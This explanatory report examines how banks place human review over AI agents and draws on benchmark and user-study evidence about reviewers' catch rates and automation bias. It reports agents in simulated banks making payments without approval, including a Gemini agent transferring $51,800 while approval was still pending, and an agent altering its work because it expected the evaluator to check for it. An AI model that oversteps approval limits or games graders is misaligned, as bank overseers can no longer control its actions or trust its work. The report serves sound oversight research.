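# Human review of bank AI agents: approval before execution or sampling afterwards

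## Where can a person check the work of a bank's AI agent?

Banks use AI agents to settle card disputes, repair and send payments, and answer customers' questions. An AI agent uses a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language) to plan a series of steps and carry them out in other computer systems. Older banking software follows rules that programmers wrote in advance for each situation. An agent can take a complaint in the customer's own words, work out which records are relevant, fetch them, and post a credit to an account. It can get any of those steps wrong, so the bank has to decide whether a person checks its work before an action takes effect, afterwards, or only in some cases.

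BNY, a New York bank that mostly serves other financial firms, had 134 "digital employees" working beside roughly 48,100 people in February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). A digital employee can be a bundle of several agents with its own login and email address, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, quote Rachel Lewis, the bank's head of payment operations, on the "very specific repetitive tasks" these digital employees do.

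One of these digital employees corrects faulty payment instructions, checks details such as the country code, and submits each corrected payment for a person to review. Microsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, reports in its case study *The making of a frontier firm* that payment validations that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations have dropped by nearly 80%. Those figures don't measure how often the reviewer finds a bad correction. *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes another digital employee that handles client emails. When a fund manager in Hong Kong writes at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that hasn't settled, the agent can pull the records and draft a reply, which a human manager reads before it goes out.

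Commonwealth Bank of Australia says its AI agent looks for suspicious patterns in payments data and proposes new rules for detecting fraud (CommBank, 2026). The bank's fraud analysts review and approve each new rule before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, so it is well past the pilot stage. The bank doesn't report how many proposed rules the analysts reject, which would be the most informative figure about the review.

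The term "agentic bank" has no agreed definition, and Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt". A bank's own agents differ from the outside agents that customers send to log in on their behalf, because the bank sets its own agents' permissions and can make them stop and wait for a person. Daly (2026) reported in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and other large banks have restricted or blocked outside agents because they struggle to tell activity that a customer authorised from the activity of a rogue agent.

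### Maker-checker

Banks have long used the maker-checker rule, also called the four-eyes principle, under which one employee (the maker) prepares an action and another (the checker) must approve it before it goes ahead. For example, a clerk enters a $40,000 payment to a supplier, and the banking system holds it as pending. A colleague compares the entry with the customer's original instruction, then releases it or sends it back. The system blocks any release from the login that made the entry. Many banks ask for a further approval above a certain amount.

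The rule guards against both error and theft. A second reader may spot a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, and a dishonest clerk can't steal without an accomplice. Both protections depend on the checker comparing the entry with a source other than the maker's own account, such as the signed instruction, and not just confirming that the entry is complete and tidy.

Approval before execution, also called blocking approval, is maker-checker with an AI agent as the maker. The agent prepares an action, which takes effect only once a person approves it. CommBank's fraud rules and BNY's corrected payments follow this pattern, which CommBank calls human-in-the-loop oversight. A clerk's limited daily output keeps the checker's queue short, but an agent has no such limit. The agent also tends to assemble the evidence as well as the entry, so a checker who reads only the agent's summary no longer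 has the independent source that made maker-checker work.

### A card dispute from claim to closed case

Card disputes are a natural place to compare ways of checking an agent's work because they are numerous, mostly small, and follow a regular course. In November 2026 the Canadian bank BMO announced an agent that helps its employees resolve clients' credit card transaction issues, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026). Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One's AI stairway to heaven* describes a CommBank agent that deals directly with customers. It takes a dispute in the customer's own words, makes judgements from the customer's photographs and asks for missing information in the same conversation. The bank hoped to process simple claims in minutes, where they might have taken a day or two, and to credit the account almost immediately.

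The running example here is an invented agent of the same general kind, which handles debit-card disputes at a retail bank. A customer tells the bank that they never made a $150 charge from an online shop. With a debit card, the money has already left the customer's account, whereas on a credit card it would still be an unpaid item on a bill. The agent handles the case in six steps, and a person could intervene at any of them, before the first, or after the last.

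| Stage | What the agent does | What a person could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Before any case | Nothing yet | Set limits, such as the largest credit the agent may post |
| Reading the claim | Sorts it: stolen card details, a double charge, goods that never arrived | Confirm the type of claim |
| Gathering records | Pulls the transaction, the account history, the merchant's details and the customer's documents | Check that these are the right records and that nothing is missing |
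| Deciding | Chooses to pay or refuse, and gives reasons | Accept or change the decision |
| Posting or refusing | Credits the account, or records a refusal | Release the entry or stop it |
| Writing to the customer | Drafts and sends the email | Read and correct the draft |
| Closing the case | Marks the case as finished | Keep it open for more evidence |
| After closing | Nothing more | Read the finished file and reopen it if it is wrong |

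Products on the market place human review at different stages. *Standalone AI agents in Financial Services Operations*, documentation from the software company ServiceNow, describes agents that automate the routine steps of a dispute, including assessing the merchant's credibility, but leave the final decision to people. ServiceNow's *Dispute communication AI agent* (2025) describes another agent that fills in an email template, including for denials, and produces a draft for review. A ServiceNow vice president went further in American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard accelerate AI tools for businesses*, saying that AI can automate the whole process of intake and resolution. A bank that buys a dispute agent therefore still has to decide where to put human review.

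The choice of stage matters because a mistake at one stage can affect the later ones. Suppose the agent gathers the wrong transaction record, for a purchase the customer really did make at the same shop. Its refusal and the email explaining it will then be consistent with the wrong evidence, so a reviewer who sees only the refusal and its reasons is unlikely to notice the mistake. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, similarly told Daly that tests of single steps such as transaction approval are no longer enough, and that auditors must test the agent's whole sequence of actions, including unexpected paths.

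Limits that a bank sets before an agent's first case are also a form of checking, though an easily overlooked one. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they supervise coding agents, and found four kinds of work: control in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and none of the work studied was in banking. Planning each job with the agent or watching it work makes sense for a developer with a handful of tasks, but a bank probably could not do either for thousands of small disputes a day. Control in advance suits banking much better. Capital One, a US bank, confined its first customer-facing agent to car shopping, where it books test drives and estimates trade-in prices, and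 kept it away from credit decisions, according to Euromoney. Even there, a person behind the scenes checked key outputs, for example to make sure that the agent had not proposed an appointment at midnight on a Sunday.

### Reversing an entry and recovering money

The usefulness of a late check depends on what the bank can still undo. A credit to a customer's account is an entry in the bank's own books, so if the agent posted it by mistake, the bank can reverse it while the money is still in the account. Once the customer has spent the money, reversing the credit leaves the account overdrawn, and the bank has to collect a debt from a person who may have believed in good faith that the money was theirs.

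Money that has left the bank is harder to get back. If an agent that pays invoices sends a wire or an instant payment to the wrong company, the bank can't reverse the payment with an entry on its own books. It has to ask the receiving bank to return the money, which sometimes works, but the recipient may refuse or may have already emptied the account.

A wrong refusal is somewhat harder to reverse than it looks, even though no money has moved and the bank can change its mind later. In the meantime, the customer has gone without $150 and perhaps missed a rent payment. Card networks also limit how long a bank has to claim a disputed sum back from the merchant's side, so a bank that overturns a refusal months later may lose money it could have recovered earlier. The bank also cannot unsend the email, and a customer who accepts the explanation in it may never raise the matter again.

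Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on how much time has passed as well as on the kind of action. A bank can easily correct a mistaken credit after ten minutes, but after ten days it may have to recover the money through collections.

### Four arrangements for the same dispute

With approval before execution, the dispute agent reads the claim, gathers the records, reaches a decision and then stops. A reviewer sees the customer's claim, the evidence, the proposed credit or refusal and, if the bank has set it up that way, the draft email. Every case waits for a reviewer, including the great majority in which the agent was right. The reviewer can change the decision or send the case back, and nothing needs undoing because the decision hasn't taken effect yet. If the reviewer approves a wrong decision, it takes effect like any other.

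Exception-only escalation lets the agent finish most cases alone. A trigger (a rule, a score or a signal from the agent itself) sends the rest to a person. The bank might set triggers for claims above $500, customers with several recent disputes, and cases the agent marks as uncertain. The reviewer sees only the flagged cases, in full, and can still stop the action because those cases wait for review. In the other cases, the credit has already posted and the email has gone out, so the bank can reverse a mistake only if someone happens to discover it. CommBank's plan for its dispute agent, with quick settlement for simple claims and more human involvement in fraud, looks similar.

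In batch sign-off, the agent prepares and lists decisions over a period such as a morning. A supervisor sees perhaps 300 lines, each with a name, an amount and a proposed outcome, along with the totals. The supervisor may open a few files, then releases everything with one approval. Every case waits for that approval, so a claim that came in at nine o'clock waits longer than one from just before noon. Before release, the supervisor can remove any line without having to undo anything. After release, all 300 actions take effect together, and the bank has to correct any mistakes one account at a time.

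With sampling after execution, the agent completes every case without stopping, so no customer waits for a check. Later, often the next day or week, quality assurance staff select a share of the closed cases and read them. They can see the entire file, including the email sent to the customer and any reply. But every mistake they find has already taken effect, so they can act only on what the bank can still reverse or recover. They also don't see the cases outside the sample.

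A bank can use different arrangements for different parts of the job. It could require approval for refusals and sample the credits, or let the agent post credits freely while a person reads every denial email.

### The example's assumed figures

The figures below for comparing the arrangements are round numbers assumed for the invented dispute agent, and no bank reported them.

- The agent handles 2,000 cases a day.
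- It gets 1% of them wrong, which is 20 cases a day.
- A review takes 6 minutes and costs $5.
- A wrong case does $150 of harm on average, to the customer or to the bank.
- The catch rate is 70%: a reviewer notices 70% of the wrong cases that come up for review.

Without any checks, the harm would be 20 times $150, or $3,000 a day. The review cost is equivalent to $50 an hour for a reviewer's pay and overheads. Six minutes is close to what BNY's payment validations used to take, though a dispute with photographs and a long account history could easily take longer. The 1% error rate is a placeholder, since real rates vary with the agent and the task. The 70% catch rate is the least certain figure. It applies only to cases that a person examines, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from someone reading a full file and someone scanning a list of 300 lines.

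Three measures describe how an arrangement performs. Errors caught is the number of the day's 20 wrong cases that a person finds. Cost is what the bank spends on reviews, compared with the harm from the wrong cases that nobody stopped in time. Customer delay is the time a case spends waiting for a person, beyond the time the agent needs. The count of errors caught also needs to show when each one was found. A reviewer who stops a wrong refusal before it goes out and a quality checker who finds one eight days later have each caught one error, but the second customer has been without the money for eight days.

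## What mistakes do AI agents make in banking work?

At the assumed error rate of 1%, the dispute agent gets 20 cases a day wrong, and a reviewer's chances of noticing them depend heavily on the type of mistake. A payment to the wrong account may take seconds to spot, but a wrong figure the agent worked out from six documents could take half an hour. The most detailed evidence on agents' mistakes comes from simulated banks, where researchers can record every step an agent takes and already know the right answer.

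### Fifty tasks at two simulated banks

In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) built two such banks and gave AI agents 50 tasks in them. Most are harder than a card dispute. For example, an agent may have to pay off a truck loan from the proceeds of a sale or work out how much a business may still draw on its credit line. In half of the tasks, the agent gets one assignment and works alone. In the other half, it assists a bank manager simulated by a language model, who supplies information, changes instructions partway through and approves or denies requests. Four models (OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and xAI's Grok 4.7) each attempted every task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

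To grade each attempt, fixed computer checks compare the payments, balances and approvals in the bank's records with what the task required. A language model then judges what those checks can't, such as whether an email to the customer describes the state of a loan truthfully. An attempt that fails any mandatory requirement scores zero, and a full pass requires meeting every requirement that applies. The main judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also being tested and so graded its own attempts along with the others. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also being tested, regraded every attempt, and the two judges agreed about 98% of the time on whether an attempt deserved a full pass.

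Full-pass rates ranged from 34% (Grok) to 55% (Sol) on the tasks without a manager, and from 36.5% (Gemini and Grok) to 44% (Opus) with the manager.

### What a reviewer would need to see

The table sorts errors by how much a reviewer has to look at before anything seems wrong, with examples from the invented dispute agent.

| What the reviewer needs | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| The single action and its approval | The agent posts a $900 credit when its limit is $500 |
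| All the actions in the case | The email promises a credit that the agent never posted |
| The source records | The refusal rests on a different purchase at the same shop |
| Many cases side by side | The agent refuses customers who write broken English more often than others with the same claim |

Payments without approval belong in the first row. The agents working with the simulated manager needed approval for large payments and fee waivers. Rupawalla audited nine of these tasks and found that the agent took such an action in 255 attempts and broke the rule in 41 of them. In 31 of the 41, the agent had no prior approval, and in five it paid more than the approved amount. The other five look fairly harmless, because Sol paid off a loan with the correct sum but had approval for $20.47 more. Gemini's worst case is harder to excuse. It had approval to transfer $43,650, found evidence that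 supported $51,800, asked for approval of the larger sum, read that the request was still pending, and transferred the $51,800 anyway. The manager approved it about three minutes later.

Grok made no unapproved payments in 67 attempts, although its overall pass rates were the lowest or joint lowest in both halves of the test. Obeying approval rules and doing the work correctly seem to be separate abilities. A reviewer or a simple program can catch unapproved payments by comparing each payment with its approval. The simulated bank let the transfers through because the approval rule was only an instruction to the agent, whereas a maker-checker system would have held them.

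The error in the second row is harder to catch for a reviewer who approves entries one at a time. In one task, the agent had to credit a business for two returns, less processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40. It could either deduct the fees from the credits or post the full credits and charge the fees separately. In 27 of 32 attempts, spread across all four models, the agent did both and so charged the fees twice. This left the customer $344.20 short in 23 of those attempts. In the other four, all by Grok, the agent also overlooked an earlier refund, so the customer received too much despite the double fees. In the 23 attempts that left the customer short, each credit was a correct net amount and each fee was correct, so the error showed only in the sum of the four entries.

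Missing steps can also be found only by looking at the whole case. Without a manager, the agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 of 800 attempts, but in 173 of those (30%) they didn't complete the required actions. One task asked the agent to separate a customer's documented receipts from the unexplained ones and open follow-up requests. Agents got the main answer right in 30 of 32 attempts but completed the task in only one. In the failures that Rupawalla inspected, agents had confused record numbers, left a draft without its updates, or created follow-ups without linking them to the customer's case. Approval before execution offers little protection against omissions, because reviewers aren't asked to approve steps the agent doesn't take. To find omissions, a reviewer has to check the finished file against a list of what it should contain.

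### Errors that only the source records reveal

Another task was to divide a partnership's assets among three people with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. There was $40,000 in cash to pay out, $19,000 in securities that the partners had already received, and an unpaid debt of $275 that now belonged to the first partner. The $275 couldn't be paid out yet, but it counted towards that partner's share. The first partner should therefore have received 40% of $59,275, less $7,000 in securities and the $275, which is $16,435 in cash. In 15 attempts the agent left out the debt and paid $16,600. This left the other two partners $96.25 and $68.75 short, but the payments still added up to $40,000, so a supervisor who checked only the total would have approved them.

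AI agents make similar errors in accounting tests. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) describes an agent that mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. Someone would have to open the report to see the error. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, 44% of the attempts with wrong final figures went wrong because the agent misread the instructions. Some agents paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month. Stronger agents made far fewer technical slips, but no fewer misreadings or errors of professional judgement. If that pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be harder for reviewers to spot, in files that look tidy.

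*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the closest match to the dispute agent, simulated a bank's customer service with 97 tasks and about 700 policy documents. In one task, the agent files a dispute correctly and the system replies that it is under review. The customer then says that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents posted the credits without checking their status. Trusting the customer's word accounted for about 4% of the failures, while poor searching and unwarranted assumptions accounted for about 23%. The best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks in March 2026. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which comes from the same framework, has since reached 51.3%.

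These tests grade each attempt against its own answer key, so none of them can show the kind of error in the table's last row. If an agent is slightly too strict with one group of customers, each refusal may look defensible, and only the refusal rates over hundreds of cases will reveal the problem.

### Scattered and systematic errors

A scattered error is a one-off, and the agent might well get the same case right on another try. A systematic error is a single fault that makes every case of a certain kind wrong. The dispute agent's 20 daily errors could be unrelated, or they could all come from one fault, such as treating every hotel deposit as a final charge. If they share that fault, 1,000 customers would have the same wrong outcome after 50 days, but a reviewer who understands one of the cases can use it to look for the rest.

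Repeated attempts help to tell the two apart. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so an agent can take different steps each time it does the same task. In Bank-World, four models attempted each of 50 tasks eight times. Of the 200 pairings of model and task, the model passed every attempt in 23, some in 126, and none in 51. The Gemini agent that transferred $51,800 too early in one attempt waited for the manager's approval in another. Even newer models are inconsistent. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of everyday office work, the best agent solved 84% of the repeated tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50% in all three.

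Only some of the 51 pairs without a pass are systematic errors. Opus never passed a task about the sale of a crane, but it failed different requirements from one attempt to the next. In other tasks, the error was the same to the cent. All 15 wrong divisions of the $40,000 produced identical payments, and Gemini made those payments in all eight attempts.

In the most striking case, the agent had to pay suppliers from a $40,000 credit facility. The customer had already drawn $11,313.78, and existing drafts and a reservation took up another $21,000, which left $7,686.22. In 31 of 32 attempts, across all four models, the agent instructed payments of $19,000, the amount that would have been available if the customer had drawn nothing. In the remaining attempt, it instructed $24,200. In an attempt that Rupawalla traced, the agent had read the drawn amount in the loan record but left it out of the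 calculation.

This limits how much a bank can gain from the cheap safeguard of running the agent twice and sending any disagreement to a person. That should expose many scattered errors. It would also have exposed the wrong division of the $40,000 if the second run had used Opus or Sol, which got it right every time. With the supplier payments, two runs would almost always have agreed on $19,000, even with models from different companies. Benchek and colleagues also found shared errors, including an incorrect cost entry that two models from different developers took from the same source.

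A bank's agent mostly handles many similar cases rather than one case repeatedly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) comes closer to this by giving agents small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of whom demand payment twice. Of 960 runs, 175 failed, and duplicate payment was the main fault in 55 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A bank that switches to a cheaper model from the same company could therefore introduce a systematic error, even if it changes nothing else.

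### What simulated tasks leave unknown about a live bank

Tests like Bank-World are good evidence of how agents fail, but poor evidence of how often. Bank-World's pass rates don't mean that a bank's agent would get half its cases wrong, because the tasks are long, with a median of 33 software operations in the model solutions, and a small lapse is enough to lose the full pass. In 31 of 32 attempts at an equipment financing task, the agent overwrote a review note and dropped the statement that the supporting documents were attached. That is a real fault in a bank's records, but in most of those attempts it cost no customer any money. Pass rates also depend on how the tasks are selected. Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly, and no model then passed more than 2.6% of them on all eight runs. All these results are compatible with an error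 rate of 1% on routine $150 disputes.

Agents could make more or fewer mistakes with real customers than with simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks and found that the simulated users were more cooperative, giving more information at the start and objecting less when things went wrong. But *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer.

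The tests themselves may be unreliable, partly because agents sometimes notice that they are being tested. During the development of Bank-World, a Gemini agent split a $204 credit in two because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions". The split did no harm, but an agent that changes its work because it expects to be graded may work differently when it doesn't. Answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in a widely used test of airline agents. Rupawalla checked the grading at length, for instance by confirming that a reference solution to every task earns full marks, but outsiders can't repeat those checks because the tasks and graders are private.

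A bank can better estimate an agent's error rate on its own work by testing the agent on past cases, several times each. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, with more where mistakes would be costly, and a report on recurring failures and the frequency and severity of errors. Old disputes are useful test cases because the bank has a recorded decision for each one, though some of those decisions will be wrong.

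## How many errors does approval before execution catch?

Only approval before execution has a person look at each case while there is still time to stop a mistake. Tests before launch can't replace this review because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, nobody can test every sequence of steps a flexible agent might take. Some faults will therefore first appear in live work. If a new fault spoils 20 disputes in a day, reviewers get 20 chances to notice it before any customer suffers.

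Approval also establishes who is accountable for a decision. When a reviewer releases a $150 credit, the bank records the reviewer's name, and an auditor can ask that person what the evidence showed. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, sees the main danger as managers "outsourcing judgement they are accountable for", according to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*.

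### The share of errors that get through

Suppose an agent gets a share p of its cases wrong, and reviewers notice a share d of those wrong cases. The share of all cases that are wrong and still take effect is then

p × (1 − d)

For the dispute agent, the error rate p is 1% and the catch rate d is 70%, so errors remain in 0.3% of cases, or 6 cases a day. Reviewers stop the other 14 errors, which reduces the daily harm from $3,000 to $900.

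The formula leaves out correct decisions that a reviewer overturns by mistake. The dispute agent gets 1,980 cases a day right, so reviewers who wrongly changed 1% of them would create about 20 new errors a day, more than the 14 they stopped. A bank that counts only the agent errors its reviewers catch would miss these new errors.

### Catch rates in experiments

The measured catch rates come from programmers, clinicians and other people outside banking, and they are mostly well below 70%.

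Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user to approve a command before running it, which is a small case of approval before execution. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent, and one permission request in each session had its text replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

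Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, whereas a dispute reviewer is paid and has minutes, not seconds, for each case. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

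People who had time to look for a hidden fault did better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that passed the automatic checks, although the instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they succeeded and 5.8 minutes when they failed, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Participants were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures with a valid rating.

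How an agent presents its work may also affect how many errors reviewers catch. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The mix of tasks differed between the displays, which may account for part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

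*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of seeing the machine's answer. On cases that an AI system had got wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time on their own and 50% when they also saw the AI's answer. That drop is a sign of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output and tending to discount information that contradicts it. A dispute reviewer with this bias might accept a refusal that the file doesn't support, or never look for a missing receipt because the agent didn't mention one. In a Wolters Kluwer survey cited by American Banker, 34% of 230 US bank professionals chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safeguards, making it the most common answer.

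| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong outputs caught | Equivalent out of the dispute agent's 20 daily errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% | About 3 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | 39% | About 8 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 people | 39% to 65%, depending on the display | 8 to 13 |
| *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* | Clinicians | 50% | 10 |

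Evidence from debt collection cases in Los Angeles is more encouraging. These cases resemble card disputes more than programming does, because the reviewer compares documents with a fixed list of rules. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 66 law students checked such cases with or without an AI assistant that cited the passages in the court files behind each recommendation. Students who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

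But the students had more time than the court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case even though the files average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The court's own reviewers had let all of these through. The audit doesn't yield a catch rate because it doesn't show how many defective cases the court stopped.

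Trained dispute staff who work from the original records and clear rules could plausibly catch 70% of errors, but a bank has no good reason to assume that figure without measuring it.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. High approval rates alone are little evidence of poor review, because they also depend on how often the agent is wrong. A perfect reviewer of the dispute agent would approve 99% of its decisions, because 1% are wrong. A reviewer who caught 70% of the errors would approve 99.3%, and one who never read anything would approve 100%, so a manager who saw only the approval rates could barely tell the three apart.

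Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a higher rate than for small individual requests. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but people also seem to look harder at one decision about a whole job than at a small request that comes after dozens of others. This loss of attention after many requests is called approval fatigue.

Some people respond by switching the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A bank can deny its reviewers an "approve all" button and ensure that a request to post a credit shows the purchase it relates to, but it can't easily stop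 a tired reviewer from clicking without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a long run of them is weak evidence that an agent should be given more freedom.

### Rare errors

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have found this effect in experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Patrick Hall of George Washington University's business school expects the same from people who check a reliable AI agent, and told American Banker that after enough days without a mistake "your brain will tune out". The dispute reviewer sees one wrong case in a hundred. At six minutes a case, that averages one error every ten hours, so a shift can easily pass without any.

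Dissanayake and colleagues saw attention fade much faster than that. Participants resolved the hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and across the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors when they see fewer of them, which can cancel out the benefit of a better agent. If a new model halved the dispute agent's errors from 20 a day to 10, but the catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, 6 errors a day would get through, the same number as before.

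### Two mistaken payments at Citi

Human checkers missed very large errors before banks had AI agents. In August 2020 Citigroup, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it paid off the entire $894 million loan, three years early. The payment had passed through three people before it was sent. Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers did not, and the dispute went to court. In September 2022 Citigroup won the right to recover about $500 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

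In the second case, in April 2024, Citi credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported. Estrada (2025), in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, reports that a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official checking the transaction for processing the next day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit had posted, and Citi reversed the entry several hours later. Citi didn't confirm the amount, but said that the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank.

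Nobody needs special knowledge to see that $81 trillion is wrong, so the two checkers were probably not paying attention. Software that rejects any credit above a fixed limit would have been a better safeguard than either of them.

### Why a second checker adds less than expected

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, they both miss 9% (30% × 30%). Fewer than 2 of the dispute agent's 20 daily errors would get through. In practice more would, because both reviewers tend to miss the errors that are hardest to see.

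Suppose that 10 of the 20 errors are obvious, and each reviewer catches 95% of them. The other 10 show up only in the source records, and each reviewer catches 45% of those. One reviewer still catches 14 of the 20 on average. Two reviewers together miss almost none of the obvious errors but about 3 of the hard ones (10 × 55% × 55%). In general, the share that both miss is (1 − d)², where d is the average catch rate, plus the variance of the catch rate from one error to another. The second check therefore adds least when the errors vary most in how hard they are to catch.

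Even this calculation assumes that the reviewers don't influence each other. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may read less carefully, and so may the first, knowing that someone else will check. With an AI agent, both may also rely on the same summary. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) points out that agreement between reviewers can overstate the quality of their work when the same AI suggestion has swayed them all.

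A second check is more useful when it draws on different evidence. A Citi employee found the $81 trillion credit through the account balances, which the first two people did not need to look at to approve the entry. For the dispute agent, one reviewer could read the file and another could compare the day's credits with the merchants' records.

### Ways to raise the catch rate

A bank can plant known errors in the review queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends this and suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. It is a sound way to measure the catch rate. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the bank would know the rate to within about nine percentage points. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, including those that reviewers can find only by checking the source records, or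 the test will overstate the catch rate. The bank must also ensure that none of the planted cases posts.

There is less evidence that planted errors make reviewers more careful, and the best of it is indirect. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions, the share of hidden faults they resolved rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Planted errors could also counter the effect of rarity. Twenty a day would double the number of errors that the dispute reviewers see and increase the number of reviews by 1%.

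The decline in Anthropic's test suggests that limiting each reviewer's workload would help. It doesn't show what the limit should be for disputes, because people answer permission requests in seconds, whereas 50 disputes at six minutes each take five hours. Any limit would also mean more reviewers or longer queues. Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct answer in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

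Those experts had given their own estimate before they saw the AI's, a precaution often proposed against automation bias, but it evidently doesn't remove the bias. Across 560 assessments, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people also made their own judgement first. Members of the general public then switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%.

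These rates are fairly low, so judging the case first probably helps, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison with the clinicians' drop from 62% to 50%. But a reviewer who works through the whole case alone loses most of the time the agent saved. A quicker version would have the reviewer pick out the disputed purchase from the account history before seeing the agent's choice.

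Rewards look less promising. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports, and bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. Participants corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra work. A bank that accepts one click for an approval but requires a written explanation for a rejection will therefore probably get fewer rejections. People who were sceptical of AI also caught more errors than people who favoured it, which gives some support to Coney's suggestion that each team appoint a weekly "AI skeptic".

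A better screen may not help reviewers catch many more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues turned their most successful display into a full interface, with links from each requirement to the evidence, and tested it on 12 other people. Those who correctly spotted an error did so faster than with the old interface, but overall accuracy was almost the same (77% against 73%). People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, against 3.6).

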